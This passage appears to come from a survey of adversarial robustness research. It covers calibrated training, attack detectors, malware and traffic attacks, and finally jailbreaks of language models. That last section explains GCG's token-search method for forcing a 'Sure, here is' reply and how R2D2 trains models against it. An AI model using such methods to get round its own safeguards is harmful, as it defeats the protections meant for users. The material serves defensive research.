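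The relation also holds in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector that is robust at ε. The best evidence that the factor of two is realistic comes from defences with mathematical guarantees, because a stronger attack cannot lower their scores. On CIFAR-10, a guaranteed classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

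The conversion needs no extra training images, so known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors, with the distance adjusted by the same factor. These include the need for more ordinary training data and the conflict between attack types that Tramèr and Boneh found. Collecting more attack samples can't overcome either limit.

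## Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which joins retraining to a threshold

The LID and Mahalanobis detectors were added to an already trained classifier. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) instead trained the classifier itself so that low confidence would signal an attack. Training requires a program that generates ℓ∞ attacks, but they set the rejection threshold using only clean images.

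Confidence-calibrated adversarial training is based on a guess about why standard adversarial training protects so poorly against unseen attacks. The standard method trains a network to give a confident, correct answer for every change within the budget, but doesn't constrain its answers outside it. The network can't sensibly stay confident for ever larger changes, because a large enough change turns a horse into something else, so fooling examples often lie just beyond the budget. Training the network to be uncertain about larger changes is much safer. Dai and colleagues later tackled the same problem by penalizing movement in the logits.

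### Less confidence with distance

In each batch, half the pictures stay clean and the program attacks the other half. The attack looks for the change δ within the budget ε that makes the network most confident in a wrong class:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ) ].

Here f_k is the network's confidence in class k, and y is the correct class. To succeed against this defence, an attack must make the network confident in a wrong class, because the threshold rejects predictions with low confidence.

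The network then trains on the attacked picture with a target that spreads probability over all K classes:

target for class k = λ × (1 if k = y, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) / K,

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ.

The constant ρ sets how quickly the correct label fades. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which makes it fade very quickly. If an attack on a CIFAR-10 picture of a horse uses half the budget, then λ = 0.5^10 ≈ 0.001, so the target is about 0.1009 for "horse" and 0.0999 for each of the other nine classes.

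| Share of the budget used | λ | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.1009 | 0.0999 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The loss on an attacked picture is the cross-entropy with this target,

− sum over k of [ target for class k × log f_k(x + δ) ],

and the loss on a clean picture is the usual −log f_y(x). For the horse at half the budget, a network that gives every class 10% has a loss of 2.30. A network that gives one class 91% and the others 1% each has a loss of about 4.15, even if that one class is "horse". Training therefore discourages confident answers on heavily attacked pictures whether they are right or wrong, and the clean half of the batch keeps the network from becoming unsure about everything.

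The softer target also avoids a conflict that can make standard adversarial training less accurate. Stutz and colleagues imagine a problem with only two possible inputs, which belong to different classes and lie exactly ε apart. One of them occurs 70% of the time. An attack can turn either input into the other, so standard adversarial training trains the classifier to give both labels at each point. The best classifier under this training always gives the more common label and is wrong 30% of the time. With the softer target, the attacked copies are labelled as an even split between the classes, so the clean inputs determine which label is favoured at each point, and the best classifier makes no errors.

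### The threshold and the thresholded error

The network rejects a picture if its highest confidence is below a threshold τ. Stutz and colleagues set τ using 1,000 clean test pictures that they kept out of the evaluation, so that the network rejects at most 1% of those it classifies correctly. On the SVHN dataset of house numbers, τ was about 0.6. The paper calls this a 99% true-positive rate because it counts clean pictures as positives, but for a detector it would usually be called a 1% false-positive rate.

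The ordinary robust error would count every rejected attack as a mistake, so they replaced it with

thresholded robust error = A / B,

where B is the number of test pictures that the network accepts in at least one version within the budget, and A is the number for which it accepts a version and labels it wrongly. If 950 pictures have an acceptable version and the attacker gets a wrong answer through on 380 of them, the error is 40%.

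### Results on larger budgets and other limits

They tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with up to seven attacks for each kind of limit. For ℓ∞, they used two versions of PGD, four attacks that don't need the network's gradients (Query-Limited, Simple, Square and Geometry), and 5,000 random changes. One version of PGD lowers confidence in the correct class and the other raises confidence in a wrong one. For ℓ0, which limits how many changes the attacker makes but not their size, Corner Search replaced Square. For each image, they counted only the most confident result from any attack.

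The table gives the thresholded robust error in per cent, so lower is better. "Standard" is adversarial training on the same half-and-half batches, with its own threshold set in the same way. Both methods used only the attack in the first row for training.

| Attack limit (MNIST; SVHN and CIFAR-10) | MNIST, standard | MNIST, calibrated | SVHN, standard | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
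|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, trained budget (0.3; 0.03) | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, larger budget (0.4; 0.06) | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2 (3; 2) | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1 (18; 24) | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| ℓ0 (15; 10) | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

The calibrated network did much better on most of the unseen attacks, though doubling the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 defeated both networks. The ℓ2 limit of 2 is loose, since changing all 3,072 colour values by the full training budget of 0.03 makes an ℓ2 change of only about 1.66. Many of these attacks therefore went further from the original than anything in training, and the method was designed to reject such distant pictures.

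Confidence-calibrated training also lost little accuracy on clean pictures. Before any rejection, the error on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 8.3% for an ordinary network, 10.1% for the calibrated network and 16.6% for a network given standard adversarial training. On SVHN, the calibrated network's error was 2.9%, lower than the ordinary network's 3.6%.

Stutz and colleagues also ran the two PGD attacks against the LID and Mahalanobis detectors, although neither attack was designed to evade them. With the ℓ∞ budget used in training, the thresholded errors on SVHN were 91.0% for LID and 73.0% for Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-10 they were 99.0% and 94.1%.

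On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error of 23.6% for the calibrated network, but all the runs together produced 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the two figures were close, at 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the calibrated network's larger gap as a sign that it was harder to break. The gap should have caused some worry, because it could equally mean that each run kept getting stuck and that a better attack would produce a higher error.

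### A stronger search

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, built a better attack, which targets each wrong class separately, tries several step sizes and random starts, and keeps the most confident result. They trained calibrated networks by the original method. Their measure, for which higher is now better, is the share of pictures that the network accepts and labels correctly when clean, and for which no attack gets a wrong answer accepted.

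| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Calibrated, original PGD attack (%) | Calibrated, new attack (%) | Standard with a threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 91.6 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 | 10.5 |

The last column gives results for standard adversarial training under both the new attack and AutoAttack. The calibrated network no longer has an advantage at the doubled budget on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 it does far worse than standard adversarial training at the trained budget. It still resists larger changes only on handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues didn't retest the ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 results, which are probably also too high because they came from the same sort of search as the results that fell when retested.

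Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, had already pointed to a possible weakness. Training ties the target to the correct class, but in use the correct class is unknown, so the network rejects inputs by its highest confidence in any class. The two would agree if the network matched its targets everywhere, but an attacker needs only one input within the budget where it doesn't.

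The method also rejects pictures that have hardly changed. Chen and colleagues found that changes of at most 0.02 could make the calibrated network reject 99.3% of MNIST test digits. This happens because the target falls steeply. A change of 0.02 is only a fifteenth of the training budget, but it lowers the target for the correct class to about 0.55. An attacker who only wants to stop a service from working could exploit this. When Chen and colleagues counted the rejection of any change up to 15% of the budget as a failure, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded on every picture against the calibrated network and on 50.1% against the standard one.

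Their own defence rejects a picture if a short PGD search near it changes the classifier's answer. They chose the search distance so that the defence rejects about 5% of correctly classified clean pictures. Adding it to a TRADES network raised the score on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 57.1% at the trained budget, and from 15.2% to 21.9% at double that budget. The defender has to run an attack generator on every incoming picture.

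### Simpler scores with clean-data cut-offs

A clean-data threshold can also flag too much certainty. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, noticed that some attacks keep pushing after the network is already fully confident, which drives the winning logit far above anything an ordinary picture produces. For each class they took the logits of correctly classified training pictures and set the cut-off at

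Q₃ + k × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles. With k = 1.5 this flagged 1.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and with k = 5 it flagged none. An attacker can avoid the cut-off by stopping as soon as the classifier is wrong.

Attack data can still enter through the choice of score. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to measure how well a picture matches ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They combine the ten matches with weights fitted to 200 clean pictures. They also show that another phrase, similar in meaning to two of the ten, separated attacks poorly, and they left it out, so the detector isn't quite as free of attack data as its fitting suggests.

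### Counting attack features in a vision-language model

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are open to the same kind of attack. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, built a detector for one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a few active features out of a large stock, here 64 out of 32,768. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 500,000 ordinary samples and then used attacks to decide which features to watch:

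1. Run 800 clean and 100 attacked pictures through the model.
2. For each feature and picture, multiply the feature's peak activity by log(1 + the number of picture regions where it is active).
3. Average these values over the attacked pictures and subtract the average over the clean ones.
4. Keep the 256 features with the largest differences.

The suspicion score is the average number of these features active per region. The threshold is the 98th percentile of scores from 100 other clean pictures, which gives an intended false-positive rate of 2%. The best version averages the scores from three layers.

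To test it on unseen attacks, they chose features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested on two stronger ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The three-layer detector caught 90% to 99% of these attacks across three image collections. It caught 28% to 58% when it used only the layer that passes visual information to the language part of the model. It caught 83% to 98% when it used only an early vision layer, perhaps because all three attacks leave similar fine texture in images.

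Wang and colleagues chose the layers and the number of features by testing on FOA-Attack, one of the two "unseen" attacks. The other, M-Attack, activates almost exactly the same features at the early layer, so neither attack is a fully independent test of the detector. They also did not test an adaptive attacker. An attacker with access to the model and the autoencoder could try to fool the model while keeping the 256 features inactive, much as Carlini and Wagner did with earlier detectors.

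Related work on robots also covers only known attacks. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to spot a digital patch that an attacker adds to a robot's camera images to disrupt its control model. They set the detector's threshold for a false-positive rate under 2%. In simulated tasks, it caught 82% to 85% of the camera frames that contained the patch, with a false-alarm rate under 1%. They leave unseen attacks and physical robots to future work.

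### How much the clean pictures guarantee

A clean-data threshold can come with a real guarantee about false alarms, if there are enough clean pictures. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use a rule that sorts n clean scores and takes the r-th lowest as the threshold, where r is the smallest rank for which

sum over i from r to n of [ C(n, i) × (1 − α)^i × α^(n − i) ] ≤ δ.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i scores out of n. The sum is the chance that the threshold is so low that the false-positive rate on all similar pictures exceeds α. The defender will accept a chance of at most δ.

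For the sparse-autoencoder detector, n is 100 and α is 2%. The percentile rule leaves about two of the 100 clean scores above the threshold, so the chance that the detector will flag more than 2% of clean pictures in general is roughly two in three. Using the highest score as the threshold would lower that chance to 0.98^100, or about 13%, and getting it below 5% would take at least 149 clean pictures. The precision figures imply that the three-layer detector flagged up to 5 of 100 clean pictures in tests on the same kind of pictures. It flagged up to 22 of 100 everyday pictures when its features and threshold came from medical ones.

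Testing a detector on clean pictures, however many, does not show how many attacks it will catch. A detector that flags 2% of all inputs at random meets a 2% false-positive target but catches only 2% of attacks. Chen and colleagues' two attacks on the calibrated CIFAR-10 network show the same problem in a serious defence. Switching from one search to the other did not change how often the network rejected clean pictures, but at the doubled budget it cut the network's score from 38.2% to 8.8%.

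Wan and Yang require a separate sample of attacks before they guarantee a detection rate. They trained their detector on PGD attacks, and it caught 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks while wrongly flagging 27 of 100,000 ordinary pictures. Those attacks targeted only the classifier, so the 99.97% rate doesn't apply to an attacker who also targets the detector.

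## Malware, network traffic and machine sensors, where valid fooling examples are costly

Any grid of pixel values is a picture, so an image attack can change the numbers freely and still produce a valid input. An attacker who alters malware to get it past a detector, however, has to make sure it still runs and does its job. Altered traffic has to follow its protocol, or the receiving computer will ignore it. Altered sensor readings have to be physically possible, so they can't show a worn engine regaining half its life from one reading to the next. Defenders who want valid fooling examples to train on face the same limits. They can also train on invalid examples, which are much quicker to make, but no attacker could use them.

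### Changing the features or the real object

A malware detector usually works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that other software extracts from the program. For Android apps, most of these numbers are 1 or 0 and record, for example, whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain system call. A feature-space attack changes the list, while a problem-space attack changes the program itself and then extracts the list again.

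Gradient methods like those used on images can alter the list, but the altered list generally can't be turned back into a program. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why for Android, where changing a 0 to a 1 means adding the corresponding code, and changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing code that the malware depends on. Code added to switch on one entry in the list can also switch on others, which *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls side-effect features. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) therefore favours generating fooling examples from real programs.

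An attack that changes each network traffic feature separately can produce values that are impossible in real traffic. Suppose a detector's features include 10 connections, 5,000 bytes and 500 bytes per connection. The attack might change these to 9.8 connections, 5,100 bytes and 510 bytes per connection. No traffic has 9.8 connections, and 9.8 × 510 is 4,998, not 5,100. Each protocol also allows only certain services.

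*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) ran seven standard attacks on a traffic classifier and found that up to 80.3% of the fooling examples broke rules like these. Discarding the invalid examples reduced the attacks' measured effect by 52% to nearly 100% in most cases. That probably makes the classifier look safer than it is, because filtering only removes invalid examples, while a real attacker would search for valid ones.

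### The price of a valid example

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on cheap, invalid examples protects against valid attacks. They studied text classification, Windows malware and the traffic of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. These are the average times their attacks took to make one fooling example:

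| Task | Attack | Valid examples? | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, which misspells words | No | 0.15 |
| Text | PWWS, which swaps in synonyms | Yes | 0.57 |
| Text | TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms | Yes | 0.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 |
| Malware | PGD | No | 0.002 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | Only by the written rules | 36 |
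| Malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 |

FENCE adjusts related traffic features together so that they stay consistent. AIMED alters program files and runs each altered file on an isolated machine to check that it still works. MoEvA2 produces a feature list that satisfies rules its team wrote, but a program with those features may not exist.

AIMED takes 45.3 seconds to make each fooling example, so it would need more than 14 years to make as many as a 200-epoch training run on CIFAR-10 uses. Dyrmishi and colleagues used only 1,500 malware samples, which would take about 19 hours to attack at that speed. Designing an attack that keeps programs working also takes far more effort than loading PGD from a standard library.

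### Training on invalid examples

For each task, the team trained one model on invalid examples and another on the same number of valid ones, then attacked both with valid examples. The valid training examples came from TextFooler, FENCE and AIMED, and the invalid ones from DeepWordBug for text and PGD for the other two tasks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Tested against | No attack training | Trained on invalid examples | Trained on valid examples |
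|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
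| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

PWWS is the fairest comparison for text because neither model trained on it. Training on misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler's synonyms did. Training on misspellings for 20 epochs instead of 5 didn't close the gap.

For botnets, training with PGD worked as well as training with FENCE, although none of PGD's examples obeyed the traffic rules. It also hurt ordinary performance less. On Virut, the AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.788 after training with PGD and to 0.719 after training with FENCE. The 100% figures deserve some caution because robust accuracy is measured only on attacks. A detector that had started flagging much more of everything would also score well, and AUROC wouldn't show this because it doesn't depend on the threshold. FENCE was also the only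 valid attack in the test.

For malware, the easily made examples were almost useless. Raising their number from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference, while 1,500 AIMED examples raised robust accuracy by 19 points and ordinary accuracy slightly, from 90.60% to 91.20%. PGD was at a disadvantage because the detector was a random forest, which has no gradients to follow, so the team made the PGD examples on a separate neural network. But MoEvA2, which needs no gradients, did no better, at 75.75%. All of its examples satisfied the written rules, so it isn't enough for a feature list to look valid.

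### Why PGD helped with botnets and not with malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues examined where each attack moved its examples. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks move an example the same way and 0 when the directions are unrelated. They measured distance relative to the nearest real example of the attacker's target class.

On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE moved examples in nearly the same direction, with similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. On Neris, both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. A detector that learns to rely less on that feature should resist both.

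On malware, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39. PGD moved examples by 0.02 of the reference distance on average, and AIMED by 42 times that distance. MoEvA2 changed only features that record how often each byte value occurs, while AIMED also changed many that record which system functions a program imports.

The explanation fits these two cases well but doesn't account for text. Misspellings and synonyms moved examples in similar directions (similarities of about 0.9) and by almost equal distances. On the Neris and Virut botnets, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD did. By these measures, misspellings should have worked at least as well as PGD did on botnets. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that synonym swaps reach more parts of the space around the decision boundary. That is plausible, but it adds a third factor to explain three cases.

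They advise trying a small batch of easy-to-generate examples first, because if those don't help, more won't either. A defender still needs some valid attacks to test whether the examples helped.

Resistance to valid malware attacks doesn't carry over to invalid ones either. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector that turns Windows programs into pictures and classifies the pictures. They compared PGD on the pictures with MalGuise, an attack that alters working programs. They updated the detector each month with 500 recent samples and a fixed set of older ones. The table gives the share of previously detected malware that evaded the detector after each attack.

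| Training | PGD, 8/255 (%) | MalGuise (%) | Unaltered malware caught (%) | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| PGD on old and recent malware | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on recent malware | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and recent malware | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

PGD training lowered MalGuise's success rate by less than that rate varied from month to month, so it gave no clear protection. It also lowered ordinary detection by almost 13 points, and the altered pictures it defends against may not correspond to any program. Altering only the recent malware was much better than altering the older samples as well, which took another 17.66 hours per update and more than halved the detection of unaltered malware.

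### New tools and new malware

McFadden and colleagues trained seven Android detectors against attacks that add harmless code fragments from ordinary apps to malware. Their attack program learns by trial and error which fragments to add. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attack program against the current detector, then retrained the detector on every fooling example found along the way.

Detectors trained on the learned attack then missed, on average, 9.9% of malware modified by that attack and 16.3% of malware modified by a simpler attack, which always picks the fragment with the largest immediate effect. Detectors trained on the simpler attack missed 62.4% against the learned attack and 35.6% against the simpler one. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since the simpler attack keeps choosing the same few fragments. SimCat, the image detector, also did better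 when its fitting data included several kinds of attack.

Even this protection mostly covered only the fragments used in training. When the defender trained with half of the fragments, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time using that same half and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. The new fragments were also harmless code added to an app, so an attack can be effectively new to a defender even when it is of a type the defender has trained on.

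Malware also changes over time. In the Windows data that Li and colleagues used, 27% to 50% of each month's malware families hadn't appeared the month before. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and tested them on programs collected five years later. Most of the deep networks did well only shortly after deployment. Detectors using expert-designed features generally held up better, both over time and under attack.

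The usual remedy is to keep retraining on recent samples, but this can undo adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues followed their detectors for three years, updating some of them with 400 newly labelled apps a month. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real, and higher is better.

| Defence | Average F1 over three years (%) | Attack success (%) |
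|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9 |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2 |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training once, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates with new fooling examples | 49.0 | 0.6 |

Adding fooling examples made from each month's new malware kept nearly all the benefit of both methods. But the 0.6% is probably too optimistic, because the attack program in this test was fixed in advance. Against the detectors with one-off adversarial training, the fixed program succeeded 0.1% of the time, whereas the attack with full access to the hardened detector had succeeded 9.9% of the time.

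Adversarial training also had an immediate price. In the first month of use, it lowered the average F1 from 80.4% to 74.8%.

### A score that added code can't lower

For attacks that only add content, a defender can avoid the need for attack data by changing how the detector combines evidence. Many malware detectors add up the scores of individual features. If one suspicious feature scores +5 and an attacker adds 50 harmless features that score −0.2 each, the total falls to −5 and the malware passes. If the detector used the highest feature score instead, the result would stay at +5 no matter how many harmless features the attacker added.

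In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built an Android malware detector called MalSets. It computes many values for each feature of an app, keeps the highest of each, and combines them so that the malware score never falls when one of them rises. That guarantee covers even attackers who know exactly how the detector works, but not those who remove or disguise code. In a 30-month test, none of the five families of attacks they tried evaded it.

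Earlier detectors with this property caught noticeably less malware, about 13% less in one case. MalSets avoids much of that loss, partly because it converts the text of each feature into numbers. It therefore doesn't need a fixed list of known features and can use ones that appeared after training. This matters a lot as a detector ages, because 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never occurred in the training year.

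### Engine sensors under a re-optimised attack

Fooling examples are easy to make in *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), a study of simulated jet-engine sensors. A neural network reads 30 cycles of sensor data and estimates how many cycles of use the engine has left. The attacker can use gradients to quickly find a small, bounded change to the readings, and doesn't check whether the altered readings are physically consistent. Part of the defence relies on physical limits, since an engine's remaining life can't rise and, in this data, falls by at most one cycle with each cycle of use.

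The attack is meant to cause false alarms on healthy windows, which are those with more than 60 cycles of true remaining life. Its success rate is the share of these windows for which it triggers an order for immediate maintenance that the defence doesn't stop. Windows that the defence passes to a human don't count as successes. The fixed attack adds one precomputed pattern to every window, which shifts the estimate by 65.3 cycles on average. The re-optimised attack targets each defence and stays below any threshold that defence has.

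| Defence | Share of clean windows sent to a human | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the re-optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.702 | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 0.037 | 0.485 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.504 |
| Flagging uncertain estimates | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.925 |
| Physical rule | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.046 |

The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a window of readings lies from ordinary ones, flagged every window under the fixed attack. But an attacker who accounted for the detector's threshold could typically shift the estimate by 54.1 cycles without being flagged. Adversarial training failed about as often, and with 1,000 windows in each test, the gap between 0.485 and 0.504 could easily be chance. So once the attacker adapted, training on attacks had no clear advantage over detecting unusual readings.

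The physical rule compares each estimate with the engine's recent estimates, carried forward in time. If those imply about 80 cycles left, an estimate of 15 is far too low, and the system calls a human. The 0.046 applies to an attacker who gets one attempt against an untouched history. An attacker who alters every window can lower the estimate a little at a time, because each accepted estimate becomes part of the history. In a test with an idealised version of such an attacker, 0.638 of healthy windows ended in a false alarm, so the rule did no better than the two learned defences. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt maintenance could force the system to call a human on 96.1% of queries.

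The rule's threshold needs only clean data, but Arunkumar and colleagues found that counting windows overstates how much clean data there is. The 1,745 windows they first used came from only ten engines, and consecutive windows from one engine share 29 of their 30 cycles. One false alarm can also lead to more, because the rule leaves rejected estimates out of the history. With a history of five estimates and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, a threshold set on individual windows flagged 14.0% of clean windows. Adjusting the threshold on whole engine histories reduced this to 3.4%, but the method needs at least 19 engine histories for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

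## Language models retrained on attack prompts

Any string of text is a valid prompt, so someone attacking a language model does not have to keep a program working, as a malware author does. But finding a string that fools the model takes a long search, and a defender who wants to train on such prompts has to run that search thousands of times.

### Searching through words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attack on a picture can brighten a pixel in small steps, checking the gradient after each one. An attack on text has to swap one token for another, because a token can't change slightly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible strings of ten tokens, far too many to try them all.

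Attackers who have a model's gradients often use greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase, such as "Sure, here is". Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of that phrase's probability with respect to the tokens in the added string.
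2. Use the gradient to pick several hundred promising swaps of a single token.
3. Run the model on every candidate and keep the best one.

The gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a big change. The gradient can therefore suggest good candidates, but the attacker still has to try them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, to make one attack prompt for a model with 7 billion weights.

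A defender can check at once whether an attack on a CIFAR-10 picture worked, because every picture comes with a correct label. For attacks on a language model, the defender instead needs a list of requests that the model should refuse, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and a program, called a judge, that decides whether an answer complied.

HarmBench has a list of 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with a picture. Its team wrote requests by hand, guided by their summary of four AI companies' usage policies. They left out requests that many people make for good reasons, such as help writing encryption software, which ransomware authors also need. Defenders may tune on 100 of the requests but must keep the other 410 for testing.

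*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a judge as a function of the model's answer and the original harmful request. The judge isn't given the jailbreak prompt, because the rewording may hide what the attacker wanted. A common earlier judge searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if it found none. On 600 human-labelled answers, it matched the labels 69.9% of the time, compared with 93.2% for a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained as a judge. On answers that open with a refusal but then give the help anyway, phrase matching was right 45.2% of the time and the trained judge 95.7%.

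Jailbreaks usually have no limit on how much the attacker can change the prompt, so Mazeika and colleagues give adversarial training a different aim, which is to restrict what the model will output, whatever the prompt.

### A pool of half-finished attacks

In 2023, Neel Jain and colleagues tried training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to update the attacks as the model changed, but generating them from scratch would have been slow. Their training run made 500 weight updates with eight attack prompts each. At 20 minutes per prompt, generating all 4,000 would have taken one A100 almost eight weeks.

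Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them a little at a time:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five rounds of GCG on each, against the model as it is now, and put the results back.
3. Update the model's weights on these eight prompts and on some ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, restart 20% of the pool from scratch.

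Each place in the pool comes up about 22 times during the run, so most searches continue from where they left off. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, about a tenth of the computing time that 4,000 fresh attacks would have needed.

The loss for each update is

−log(1 − p(harmful opening)) − log p(refusal) + loss on ordinary conversations,

where p is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text as its answer to the attack prompt. Suppose the model gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.5 and a fixed refusal a probability of 0.1. The terms for the attack are then about 0.69 and 2.30. If training moves the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, those terms drop to about 0.01 and 0.11. The ordinary conversations are there because a model could otherwise minimise the loss by refusing everything.

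Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B on attack prompts, and the GCG attack then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests. The lowest previous success rates were 30.2% and 31.8%, for two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Because those are different models, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Zephyr 7B is a fairer comparison because it also started from Mistral 7B and had similar conversation training, but without attacks. The R2D2 model resisted every attack in the test better than Zephyr did.

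The R2D2 model improved much less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose until the target complies. GCG succeeded about five times as often against both Llama 2 models as against the R2D2 model, but the Llama 2 models were still more robust on average across all the attacks. Much of the R2D2 model's gain was therefore specific to the attack it was trained on, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that defenders may need to train on several different attacks.

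### Shifting the word vectors

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attacked these vectors instead of the words. Their attack is almost the same as PGD on pictures, but it shifts the word vectors of a harmful request to make the harmful answer more likely. They limited the length of the change to each token's vector to a budget ε, set at 5% to 10% of the average length of a word vector, and ran the attack for ten rounds.

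The method is fast because a vector, unlike a token, can change by small amounts, so the attack can follow the gradient directly instead of testing hundreds of token swaps.

| | R2D2 | Word-vector attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per attack | 2,565 | 10 |
| Gradient computations per attack | 5 | 10 |
| Seconds per weight update on one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 |

By this count, each attack takes 128.5 times less computation than one in R2D2, whose five rounds are already far fewer than a full GCG search uses. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the whole training takes 299 times less. That figure is less certain, because they counted 2,000 weight updates for R2D2 while Mazeika and colleagues describe 500. With 500 updates, the saving would be a quarter as large, or about 75 times.

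They combined this attack with two training losses. CAT is close to R2D2's loss and also uses ordinary conversations. CAPO needs no conversations. It compares the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer in the trained model, under attack, with the same odds in the original model without an attack. If h is the logarithm of the ratio between these odds, the loss is

(h − 1 / (2β))².

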